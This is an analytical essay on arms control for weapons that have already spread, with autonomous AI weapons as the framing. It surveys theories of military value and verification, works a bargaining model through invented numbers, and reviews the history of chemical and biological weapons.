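# Governing military technology after it has spread: the historical record and autonomous AI

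## Dual-use technology and rules that come late

Arms control is any agreed restraint on developing, making, holding, transferring or using weapons. Rulers and churches tried to restrict poison and the crossbow long before governments tried to restrict nuclear missiles. A few agreements, such as the ban on blinding lasers, came before armies relied on the weapon, but others came after several states had bought it, trained with it and planned wars around it. A late rule usually involves a sacrifice by possessor states, meaning states that already hold the weapon. Governments now face this problem again with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once somebody has activated them, and with other military uses of artificial intelligence (AI).

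Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, observe that a ban may be easier to achieve before militaries have integrated a weapon into their arsenals, and that each additional country that has the weapon is another government that must agree to the rule. But the drafters of early rules have to guess how the weapon will develop. Before the First World War, the European powers banned releasing poison gas from projectiles, but not by other means. The wording therefore allowed Germany to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915.

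### Four terms

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications, as nearly all technology does to some degree. The small camera drone is an everyday example. A commentary in War on the Rocks describes estate agents, wedding photographers and farmers flying these drones with no particular skill and no maintenance crew. In October 2016 the Islamic State used a cheap-looking drone carrying explosives to kill two Kurdish soldiers. In *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) took this attack as a sign of how armed groups would use drones. Technologies differ in how easily an outsider can tell the military uses from the civilian ones (distinguishability) and in how widely armed forces and the economy rely on them (integration).

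Diffusion is the spread of a technology, and of the ability to use it, from its first holders to others. Everett Rogers, the scholar most associated with the idea, studied how farmers take up new methods. When a farmer sees a neighbour's crop-monitoring drone, buys one and learns to fly it, the learning is as much a part of diffusion as the purchase. Proliferation is a narrower term for the spread of a weapon to more states or armed groups. A government's purchase of its first armed drones from Turkey is proliferation even if its air force cannot yet fly them well.

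The 1899 Hague agreements banned expanding bullets from war. Police forces use them widely today, partly because they are less likely to pass through their target and hit a bystander. Like much arms control, the ban restricts use in one setting rather than the technology itself.

### Kinds of rule

A regime is the set of treaties, informal understandings, institutions and habits that govern one kind of weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) sort a regime's possible rules by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply, from access to the underlying science to conduct on the battlefield.

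A ban on possession forbids states to make or keep a weapon. The treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions do this, but they don't restrict knowledge of how the weapons work. A limit on numbers lets states keep a weapon up to a ceiling, as New START did for American and Russian long-range nuclear arms. A ban on transfer forbids holders to pass the weapon, or the means of making it, to others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains such a ban, along with a promise by states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. The Missile Technology Control Regime has a similar aim but is a supplier club, a group of exporting states that coordinate their export controls without a treaty.

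Rules of use restrict how armed forces use their weapons but don't limit which weapons they can have. Maritime law, for example, once required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant crew aboard before sinking the ship. Confidence-building measures (notices, hotlines, codes, exchanges of information) lower the risk of misjudgement, and a government can accept them without limiting its arms.

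These rules place very different burdens on states that already have the weapon. A ban on possession requires them to destroy what they paid for, and the loss grows with every year of delay. A ban on transfer reduces their export sales but may protect their lead, and most of the burden falls on states that do not have the weapon yet. A rule of use has little effect on them until a war starts, when it may become a serious constraint.

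Any of these rules can be a treaty, a custom, a political declaration or an unspoken understanding. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that legal status seems to make little difference to whether a rule holds. The United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons without any formal agreement, and Lamberth and Scharre attribute restraint mainly to the fear that a rival will respond in kind. Their conclusion rests on case histories that they selected and interpreted. They grant that a treaty often helps rivals see where the limit is, but their conclusion leaves open how much it helps.

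### Why some weapons spread faster than others

The faster a weapon spreads, the more possessors a late rule has to bind. The best-known account of that speed is adoption-capacity theory, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz presented in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In this theory, speed depends on two requirements. The first is financial intensity, which covers what each unit costs and whether commercial industry already makes the underlying goods or only defence firms do. The second is organisational capital, an armed force's capacity to change how it recruits, trains, promotes and fights. Young organisations that experiment and define their job broadly tend to have more of it.

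Horowitz hypothesised that the more money or reorganisation an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads and the less likely any given state is to attempt it. *Emerging Technology + International Security*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Lin-Greenberg, arranges the results in a grid. Chemical warfare requires little money or reorganisation and spreads fast. Nuclear weapons require a great deal of money but comparatively little reorganisation, while blitzkrieg, the German combination of tanks, aircraft and infantry in the Second World War, requires a great deal of reorganisation but comparatively little money. Nuclear weapons and blitzkrieg both spread at a moderate pace. Carrier warfare requires a lot of both money and reorganisation and spreads slowly.

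The aircraft carrier shows how the organisational barrier works. Britain's Royal Navy invented it in 1918 but treated it as a platform for spotter planes, because battleships and the admirals who understood them dominated the service (Horowitz 2018, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*). The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and saw that a carrier could be a moving airfield with striking power of its own. Even after this was widely understood, carriers were very hard to copy, because a navy has to run the ship, launch and recover aircraft, and coordinate both with the rest of the fleet. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and by 2018 China was only beginning to be competent after two decades of work. Most other states chose to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles, according to a review of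 Horowitz's book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*.

Small drones are the opposite case. Commercial demand paid for much of the technology, and the drones are cheap. A Hoover Institution commentary puts the price of the Sting, a Ukrainian drone that hunts other drones, at about $3,000, and that of the larger Iranian Shahed attack drone it shoots down at more than $50,000. As cheap drones became available, their numbers grew. Airforce Technology's *The West strengthens its drone supply chains* puts Ukrainian launches at an estimated 10,000 a month in 2023 and 10,000 a day in 2025, and Ukrainian production in 2025 at four to five million. Horowitz, by then a former Pentagon official, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the world had entered an era of "precise mass", in which autonomy, fifty-year-old precision guidance and commercial manufacturing put accurate weapons within reach of essentially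 any country.

Cheap technology is not necessarily adopted quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) used autonomous drones as its case study of the barriers that slow the adoption of AI in the American armed forces. It expects physical autonomous systems to spread through those forces with more difficulty than software for analysts. Horowitz had similarly observed that an air force run by fighter pilots was slow to invest in uncrewed aircraft. A state can therefore hold a weapon long before it can use it to full effect, so a count of the states that hold it will overstate how many can use it well.

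The theory also has gaps. It covers what a state needs to adopt a weapon but explains little about why the state wants it. Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons relied on an alliance with the United States for protection instead. The theory's second variable, reorganisation, is also hard to measure. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, critics objected that Horowitz had used age to judge the flexibility of terrorist groups, when size would have been a better proxy. This measurement problem hardly matters where cost and reorganisation lead to the same prediction, as they do for carriers and small drones, but it could change the prediction where they conflict.

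### How late the rules came

The table lists five weapons and the main rule for each. The years are when states adopted or signed the rule; each treaty entered into force two to four years later. The numbers of holders are order-of-magnitude estimates, except for nuclear weapons. The nuclear figure counts the five states that had tested a device by 1968 and leaves out Israel, which has never declared an arsenal.

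| Weapon | First major use or test | Main rule | Kind of rule | Holders at the time | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | 1915, chlorine at Ypres | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Ban on use | Several, among them the main armies of the war | 10 years |
| Poison gas | 1915 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Ban on possession | Several; the United States and Russia held most of it | 78 years |
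| Nuclear weapons | 1945, test and two bombings | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Ban on transfer and on new holders | 5 | 23 years |
| Ballistic missiles | 1944, German V-2 | Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | Coordinated limits on export | More than a dozen | 43 years |
| Anti-personnel mines | 1939–45, mass use | Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Ban on possession, use and transfer | Most armies | 52 to 58 years |
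| Armed drones | 2001, American strikes in Afghanistan | Joint declaration, 2016 | Non-binding principles on export and use | About a dozen | 15 years; no binding treaty |

Each lag depends on which starting date and which main rule are chosen. Gas has two lags because it has two main rules: a ban on use in 1925, 10 years after the 1915 starting date, and a ban on possession in 1993, 78 years after it. Counting mines from 1862, when shells were buried in the American Civil War, would give a lag of 135 years. The rules also differ in kind, so a short lag may only mean that states agreed to a weaker rule. Armed drones have a shorter lag than nuclear weapons because a declaration counts as their main rule. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, finds no dedicated, binding instrument on armed drones.

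That declaration also shows that important exporters and buyers can stay out of a late rule. Jensen (2016), in *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade*, reported that 44 countries joined the United States in publishing it on 5 October 2016 and that the total had reached 48 by late October. China and Israel, both major exporters, did not join, and neither did France and the United Arab Emirates, both important buyers.

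The number of countries with armed drones depends on the definition used. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann wrote in December 2016 that almost a dozen countries had them. Six months later CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, used a much looser test and counted more than 30 that "have or are developing" them. The campaign group Drone Wars UK counts only medium-altitude, long-endurance aircraft, which are large, reusable and able to stay up for many hours, and omits one-way attack drones. It found 26 holders in its *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022), four of them perhaps without a working system, and 48 in *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025). Turkey was the first supplier to 23 of the 48.

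Years seem to be a poor measure of lateness when these figures are compared with the nuclear row. Twenty-three years after the first nuclear test, five states had the bomb. About twenty-four years after the first American drone strikes, 48 states had large armed drones, and nobody had a full count of the small ones. Adoption-capacity theory explains part of the difference. Some of the rest is probably due to one country's willingness to sell, a policy that could have been different.

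States also had trouble judging what they were regulating. In 2016, the year of the declaration, Horowitz and his co-authors argued that the drones of the time would not transform warfare because air defences shot them down too easily, though they expected swarms, stealth and speed to change that. Horowitz later used the term "precise mass" to describe a change in the character of war. A government deciding in 2016 how much restraint to accept could reasonably have chosen a lot or a little.

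### Four results

Scharre and Lamberth count arms control as successful when it restrains which weapons states develop, how many they produce, or how they deploy or use them. They add that most agreements succeed only partly and that some work only for a time. For weapons that have already spread, it helps to judge separately whether armies use the weapon less, whether holders' stocks shrink, whether the weapon spreads more slowly to other states and groups, and how long the restraint lasts.

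A regime can do well on one of these and badly on another because each depends on different actions by different governments. Restraint in use can even depend on large stockpiles. Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the Geneva Protocol but declared that it would no longer bind them once any country broke it. That turned a ban on gas into something close to a promise not to use it first, and a state that makes such a promise has a reason to keep gas for retaliation.

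The Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, but it lets five states keep theirs. The slow spread of the bomb after 1968 is therefore compatible with a combined American and Soviet stockpile that kept growing into the 1980s. Results also depend on which states join, because a ban on possession can eliminate the weapons of every member without affecting the states that fight most, if they stay out.

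Duration applies to each of the other three. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated an entire class of American and Soviet missiles, about as good a result on stocks as any agreement has had, but it collapsed in 2019. Whether thirty-two years is a long time depends on what the treaty was meant to do. It outlasted the rivalry that produced it but was no longer in force when a new one began.

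None of the four results proves that the rule caused it. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Armies may neglect such weapons even without a treaty. States also choose which treaties to join, so those that join may be the ones that would have shown restraint anyway. This selection effect is easiest to overlook when compliance appears high.

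## Theories of when states can limit weapons they already hold

States sometimes accept limits on weapons they have already bought and trained with. One explanation is that governments give up weapons they can fight without. Another concerns information: a government may want a limit and still refuse it, because it cannot check on its rival or because letting the rival check would expose its own forces. More recent work on dual-use technology builds on the argument about information to explain why some technologies are much harder to check than others.

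### Military value

*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) surveys attempts to regulate weapons from poison and the crossbow to cluster munitions. It draws six criteria from them for judging whether states will agree to regulate a weapon: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety.

Effectiveness matters most, and Watts distinguishes two kinds. A weapon may reach enemies that other weapons cannot, or it may be powerful enough to win a war. Incendiary weapons can reach soldiers inside fortifications, and states may still lawfully use them against combatants despite long campaigns over the suffering they cause. Aircraft and submarines also reached enemies that other weapons could not, and states rejected most limits on them throughout the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons are his example of a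 weapon that can decide a war. Gas terrorised and hampered troops in the First World War but did not win it, and within a few years states had agreed to restrict it.

Novelty has not consistently made weapons easier or harder to limit. States accepted early limits on gas and on bombing from balloons but resisted them for submarines and nuclear weapons. Weapons tend to escape regulation if they are medically compatible, meaning that they cause ordinary wounds that field hospitals can treat, whereas states readily banned fragments that X-rays cannot detect. In Scharre and Lamberth's summary of the last two criteria, powerful states often try to suppress weapons that disrupt the social or military order but rarely succeed, and notoriety, meaning public disapproval, can make a weapon easier to regulate.

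Deployment bears most directly on rules made after a weapon has spread. Watts uses the term for how far states have acquired a weapon, fielded it and built it into their operations. He finds that states resist bans on widely deployed weapons for a long time, though not forever, and are somewhat readier to accept rules on how they use them. But he calls the link between deployment and regulation tenuous, partly because states are unlikely to field a weapon that plainly breaks the laws of war. A weapon may therefore be undeployed because few governments wanted it, in which case early timing would do little to explain its ban.

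Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, asked the narrower question of what makes a complete ban succeed, and identified eight factors. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes soldiers unnecessary suffering or is inherently indiscriminate, and less likely if the weapon has proved militarily useful or is the only means to some goal. A narrow, clear ban also does better, as does a ban on a weapon that an earlier rule already covers, unless new technology has since made that weapon more useful. Public pressure may help, though Crootof thinks it far from decisive. The last factor is how many states support the ban and which ones, since a treaty is hard to call a success if the states that make or use the weapon don't ratify it, even if nearly every other state does.

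In Lawfare, Crootof described the eight factors as characteristics common to successful bans. To explain why those bans succeeded, the list must also be compared with failed attempts. Incendiary weapons cause intense suffering and determined campaigners opposed them, yet armies kept them. That suggests the factors about usefulness matter more than the others, and Crootof expects states to keep weapons that are lawful and uniquely effective.

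Scharre and Lamberth reduce both lists to whether states want a limit and whether they could make one work. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, which includes the injuries it causes and the danger it poses to civilians and political stability. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armed forces can obey it in practice, whether states can check on one another, and how many states have to agree.

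Scharre and Lamberth's comparison of gas with nuclear weapons is the best argument that military value matters. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering, more civilian deaths and longer-lasting damage, so states would have given them up first if they chose according to how horrific a weapon is. Gas does have some military use, because the threat of it alone makes soldiers fight in masks, which restrict their view and breathing and worsen their aim. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that for most states the added suffering and the fear of retaliation in kind outweigh this advantage.

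However, a weapon's military value is hard to measure independently of whether states agreed to limit it. Watts describes chemical weapons as both widely deployed and of doubtful effectiveness, yet armies that kept gas for retaliation valued it as a deterrent. A scholar who infers low value from a government's willingness to sign a ban cannot then use that low value to explain the ban. A fair test would use officers' opinions of the weapon from before the negotiations began, but those opinions differed between countries and changed with the technology.

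#### The tally of past attempts

Scharre and Lamberth's appendix lists 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian bans on poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. They rate 16 as successful, nine as generally or largely successful, and four as partly successful. Three were short-lived, three collapsed after the Cold War, six failed, and the outcomes of three are unknown.

Of the 41 attempts with known outcomes, 25 succeeded wholly or mostly, about 61 per cent. That figure is not the chance that a late rule will work. Five of the 16 clear successes keep weapons out of Antarctica, orbit, the moon, the seabed and nuclear-free zones, where states mostly had little or nothing to remove. Only three entries cap the numbers of existing arms. Scharre and Lamberth count the limits on strategic nuclear weapons as a success, the naval treaties between the world wars as short-lived,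 and the limits on conventional forces in Europe as a collapse. The entries also differ greatly in scope, as one covers five nuclear agreements over four decades while another covers only the moon. Talks that ended without any rule are mostly missing.

### The price of being watched

States seldom attempt arms control, though their attempts may succeed fairly often. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) observe that most arming in history has happened without agreed limits, at great cost. The world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces in 2016. Two rivals could in principle settle their disputes on the terms that an arms race would have produced, and save the cost of the race.

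The usual explanation for why states fail to agree on arms limits is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because good enough verification, the means by which states check that others keep an agreement, would remove the need for trust. A government could prove that it is not arming by letting its rival inspect it. They argue that states refuse such inspections because inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learn how to attack the base. A workable deal must therefore reveal enough to expose cheating but not so much that it helps an attacker.

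#### A deal without inspections

In the model, two states bargain repeatedly over a dispute. One may try to arm, and the other watches. In each period, the watching state either makes an offer or takes a step that also hurts itself, such as going to war, imposing sanctions or building up its own arms. Under a deal, the first state agrees not to arm in return for a better offer. If the watching state catches it cheating, the deal ends.

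Proposition 2 of the model covers a deal in which the watching state relies on its own spies and satellites. Such a deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The table defines each symbol and gives it a value. The values are invented for illustration. Each period of the dispute is worth 1, and with these values all future periods together are worth 20 today.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
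|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a payoff in the next period counts compared with the same payoff now | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret effort produces the new arms | 0.1 |
| k | Cost of one period of effort | 0.1 |
| τc | Chance per period that the watching state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded | To be found |
| W | Value to the arming state of its whole future once newly armed | 14 |
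| V | Value to the arming state of its whole future if the deal collapses | 4 |
| S | Surplus: what the two states together gain from the deal compared with its collapse | 2 |

In the example, collapse means conflict, which would leave the watching state with 14 and the arming state with 4, and destroy the remaining 2. That surplus of 2 is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance.

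The right-hand side of the condition is the temptation to cheat. One period of effort gives a 0.1 chance of gaining 10, and that chance is worth 0.95 after discounting. Subtracting 0.1 for the effort leaves 0.85.

The left-hand side is the expected punishment. A state that cheats loses the reward if its effort succeeds and everybody sees the new arms, or if the watching state detects the effort before it succeeds. The reward is worth 1.9 after discounting, so the chance of losing it must be at least 0.85 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.45. Success accounts for 0.1 of that. The remaining 0.35 must come from detection in the 90 per cent of cases where the effort has not succeeded, so the chance of detection in those cases must be about 0.39 per period.

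The result is very sensitive to how fast a state can arm. Lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the required chance of detection to about 0.16, while raising it to 0.2 increases the requirement to about 0.93, which few intelligence services could promise. A country that already has the engineers and factories is therefore much harder to hold to a deal than one that still has to acquire them.

Coe and Vaynman also conclude that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs change the balance much less when each side openly has a hundred. Governments may therefore be able to verify a reduction when they could not verify abolition.

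#### A deal with inspections

In the invented example, if the watching state's own intelligence would detect cheating only 20 per cent of the time, a deal without inspections would be impossible. Inspectors could raise the chance of detection from τc to τo, but what they learn would also help the watching state in a conflict.

Suppose inspections make conflict worth 15 to the watching state instead of 14, and 3 to the inspected state instead of 4. The inspected state now has more to gain by arming, so a deal is possible only if inspectors have a higher chance of detecting cheating than before, about 0.44. The watching state will insist on at least 15, which leaves up to 5 for the inspected state. The inspected state would get about 4.9 by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm, so it slightly prefers to stay in the deal.

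If inspections raise the watching state's value from conflict to 16, the most it will leave the inspected state is 4. The inspected state then does better by expelling the inspectors, so the deal fails even if cheating is certain to be detected. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. They also show that without this trade-off some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the inspected state could safely allow as much inspection as its rival required.

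How severe the trade-off is depends on the weapon and the country. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear bomb, with a ban on turning existing material into bombs. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants, while bomb-making can be quick, small in scale and hidden at almost any military base, so inspectors would need to see many bases. A country with a free press and civilian-owned plants also gives up less by admitting inspectors than one whose army runs the factories and whose government hides much else.

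Coe and Vaynman support the model with three histories: Iraq's resistance to weapons inspections, naval and other arms between the world wars, and the superpowers' missile negotiations. They estimate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. The trade-off need not have caused all of that arming, and they claim only that it explains a substantial share of the failures to control arms.

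Some of the model's assumptions matter for weapons that have already spread. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman assume that the state would arm without a deal. This is reasonable, since otherwise there would be nothing to explain, but it excludes states that would have shown restraint anyway. The appendix also extends the model to two states that can both arm, with similar results, but not to the dozens of holders that a cheap weapon may have.

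The model also leaves out false alarms. The watching state may miss cheating, but it never wrongly concludes that the other side is cheating. Governments do make that mistake, as the United States did over Iraq in 2002. It could be common where civilian equipment resembles weapons, and a deal that ended at every false alarm would not last long.

### Civilian uses and the problem of checking

In 2023, Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe extended the argument by asking how a technology's civilian uses affect the trade-off. Nearly every weapon can be called dual-use, so the label does little to separate easy cases from hard ones. They replaced it with two properties, distinguishability and integration.

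Distinguishability, the ease of telling military uses from civilian ones, determines how closely a rival has to look. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the equipment's physical features, how far military and civilian development follow the same path, where and how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly a state could convert civilian equipment into weapons. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship by its heavy armour and large guns, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations is harder to classify because it can also enrich uranium for bombs.

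Integration determines how much an inspector will see beyond the technology being inspected. It is high when a technology is cheap and has many uses in the armed forces or the economy. An inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about the country's non-nuclear forces, but one in a drone factory could learn about other military drones, wartime production capacity and the trade secrets of civilian firms.

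To test this, Vaynman and Volpe identified 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in the modern era. Because some of these technologies changed over time, they divided the histories into 29 episodes and rated each one high or low on both measures.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Episodes | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | Space technology 1957–1970; long-range rockets from 1970 | Limits on both |
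| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | Nuclear technology; chemical technology; long-range rockets 1944–1970 | Limits on three, with a narrow scope, inspections or both |
| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Limits in many cases, with no inspections or restricted ones |
| Hard to tell apart | High | 5 | Drones from 2006; cyber weapons; space technology from 1970 | One agreement, on biological weapons, with serious verification problems |

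They call the last group a dead zone and expect military AI to fall into it. In the largest group, which contains most conventional arms, states often avoided inspections and relied on national technical means (their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence), or let inspectors in only at agreed places and times.

#### Missiles become easier to limit

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites had located the main Soviet space-launch sites, but the Soviet space programme and missile force used the same boosters and launch facilities. American negotiators therefore asked to inspect both space-launch and missile sites. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

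By the early 1970s, missiles and space rockets looked different. The superpowers had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger to lift heavier loads and flew from well-known sites surrounded by a lot of equipment. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts easily told the two apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the superpowers went on to limit their missiles.

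Coe and Vaynman use the same two negotiations to show what happens when a state gets better at monitoring its rival. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets' divergence mattered independently of better satellites, and they cite the 1971 estimate's focus on physical differences. In the model, both the divergence and the better satellites raise τc. Because the two changes happened within a few years of each other, we cannot tell from this history how much each contributed.

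#### Anti-satellite talks fail three times

Early satellites, by contrast, did a few specialised jobs, and American analysts could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. In 1966 they thought the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide a programme to put bombs in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such weapons without provisions for verification.

During the 1970s, satellites became more versatile, and crewed spacecraft became able to approach and dock with other objects in orbit. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation, targeting and intelligence, and companies began to sell satellite services. The technology was now hard to classify as civilian or military, and it was closely tied to other military and commercial secrets.

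The superpowers tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. In the first round, the Soviets repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the shuttle was a civilian vehicle but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal sensitive information. In the last round, American officials stressed the need for on-site inspection but were unwilling to accept the exposure that came with it.

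Bad relations alone do not explain these failures. The first talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the same two governments had signed a treaty on long-range missiles that June. During the last round they agreed to intrusive inspections for intermediate-range missiles. Comparing two weapons under the same governments at the same time removes much of the influence of politics, but a government may still want one weapon more than another.

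Officials who want to keep a weapon can also find it convenient to call a ban unverifiable, which is a reason for caution with the 1984 report, since it defended a policy to Congress. The evidence from 1978 is stronger because the Carter administration had made a verifiable ban its policy. Even so, its senior officials recognised while preparing their position that verification would be extremely difficult.

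### Where the explanations disagree

Scharre and Lamberth classify anti-satellite weapons as a success, though one now under threat, because the superpowers refrained from deploying them. Vaynman and Volpe classify the same period as a failure because three sets of talks produced no treaty. Each classification is reasonable by its own measure. A dispute over verification can prevent a treaty while fear of retaliation still produces restraint, so a theory that explains when states sign treaties may be a poor guide to how they behave without one.

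The case of battleships supports the argument about information. They were effective, widely deployed and central to naval planning, so by Watts's criteria they should have been hard to regulate. But they were also large, slow to build and easy to tell from merchant ships, and the great naval powers agreed in 1922 to limit them without inspections. Those limits did not last long, which fits the military-value argument better. Easy verification may help governments reach an agreement without giving them a lasting reason to keep it.

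Biological weapons are a harder case for Vaynman and Volpe. Their theory predicts that states would have found almost no acceptable agreement once modern biotechnology had spread through medicine and industry. The military-value theory predicts that states would have been willing to renounce a weapon that acts slowly and may infect their own troops, and they did so in a 1972 treaty that Scharre and Lamberth rate as generally successful. Vaynman and Volpe count the treaty as support for their theory because its verification is so weak. But if an unverified treaty and the absence of a treaty both count as support, only a verified treaty could have counted against the theory.

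The explanations also imply different kinds of rule. If checking is the main obstacle, rules on use look attractive because a gas attack is much easier to observe than a hidden stockpile. Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing behaviour where states cannot verify limits on capabilities, though they accept that a government would learn of a violation only after the damage was done. Scharre and Lamberth found that rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances but not others often broke down in war, as happened with submarines and bombing. A simple ban on any use of a weapon may be both easier to check and more likely to hold, but governments are least likely to accept one for a weapon they rely on.

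The lack of a binding treaty on drones does not help in choosing between the theories, because all of them predict it. Military drones are useful, cheap, widely held and hard to tell from civilian models.

### The limits of hand-coded cases

Vaynman and Volpe classified every technology that met their criteria, which avoids the common weakness in historical work of using only convenient examples. They also published a codebook. But one of their four groups contains only two episodes and another only five, so changing a single judgement can alter the pattern.

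Chemical and biological weapons show how much may depend on such a judgement. Vaynman and Volpe describe both as specialised weapons with close relatives throughout the civilian economy. They class chemical technology as low-integration, because its military role is narrow, but put biotechnology after 1953 in the dead zone. There may be good reasons to treat the two differently, but if chemical technology also belonged in the dead zone, that group would include a technology covered by one of the most ambitious disarmament treaties in force, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has an inspection system.

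The choice of dates has a similar effect. The researchers split space technology into two episodes at 1970, between the treaty that succeeded and the talks that failed. The documents support a real change at about that time, but the researchers knew both outcomes when they chose the date. The episodes are also not independent, because many involve the same two superpowers and success in limiting one weapon may have helped to limit the next.

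None of these studies compares the same rivals with the same weapon under a different rule, so we can't tell from them how much restraint the rule itself produced. A second team could at least test the coding by applying the published codebook to descriptions of each technology that omit whether an agreement followed. If its results matched the originals, it would be less likely that the pattern arose because the original coders knew the outcomes.

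## Case histories of chemical and biological weapons

Governments banned biological weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and chemical weapons in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Only the chemical convention has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Comparing the two treaties is probably the closest thing in history to a test of what inspectors add. The test is rough because armies had used gas on a huge scale before they renounced it but had seldom used disease.

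### From The Hague to Geneva

In 1899 delegates at the Hague peace conference agreed not to use shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas. No army had such a shell yet. Price and Tannenwald (1996) report in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it would not matter much. The ban applied only in wars between states that had joined it, and it lapsed as soon as any other state entered the fighting.

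German troops kept to the wording of the declaration in 1915 by releasing chlorine from cylinders rather than shells. Germany also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. Both sides were soon firing gas shells, which the declaration plainly covered. By the end of the war, gas had killed about 90,000 people and injured around a million.

The failed ban still helped later negotiators. After the war, chemical firms and gas-warfare departments in the United States and Britain exaggerated what new gases could do, because the firms wanted tariffs and the departments wanted to survive. According to Price and Tannenwald, this campaign backfired by creating pressure for a new ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a panel of experts unanimously advised governments to treat gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans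 Hughes, pushed through a ban on its first use. That treaty never entered into force, but diplomats reused its clause on gas in the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

Price and Tannenwald think that the interwar agreements would have been unlikely without the 1899 declaration, because it let delegates tell themselves they were only restating an old rule. Nobody can prove this, but the preamble to the *Geneva Protocol* (1925) supports their view by justifying the ban on the grounds that earlier treaties had condemned gas.

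The Protocol bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but AMPEID's *Geneva Protocol* notes that states may still develop, make and store them. The treaty has no verification system. When France joined in 1926, it accepted the ban only towards other members, and only while an enemy and that enemy's allies obeyed it too. NTI, an American non-proliferation group, treats this reservation as typical. So many states made similar ones that NTI's *Geneva Protocol* calls the result a no-first-use agreement. Most members have since withdrawn their reservations. A chapter on the treaty's history, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026), explains that they wanted to avoid contradicting the two later conventions, which forbid the weapons under any circumstances.

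### Who used gas, and against whom

The table lists five wars in which at least one side could have used gas. "Member" means the state with the gas had ratified the Geneva Protocol.

| War | What happened | Could the other side reply with gas? | Status of the state with gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Italy used mustard gas | No | Member |
| China, 1937–45 | Japan used irritants and blister agents | Hardly | Signed in 1925, ratified in 1970 |
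| Europe, 1939–45 | No large-scale use in battle | Yes | Members, except the United States |
| Pacific islands, 1943–45 | The United States held back | Hardly | Signed in 1925, ratified in 1975 |
| Iran–Iraq war, 1980–88 | Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents | Hardly | Member |

Ratification of the Protocol explains little about which states used gas. Italy and Iraq used it after ratifying, while the United States refrained even though it had not ratified. Restraint in Europe applied only to the battlefield, since Germany murdered millions of people with gas in its camps.

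Fear of retaliation is consistent with every case in the table except the Pacific. Italy, Japan and Iraq attacked opponents who had few masks and little or no gas to retaliate with. In Europe, the two sides warned each other against using gas and kept stocks of it nearby. In December 1943, German bombers sank an American ship at Bari carrying mustard gas for possible retaliation, and the leak killed dozens of people. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its leaders wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too.

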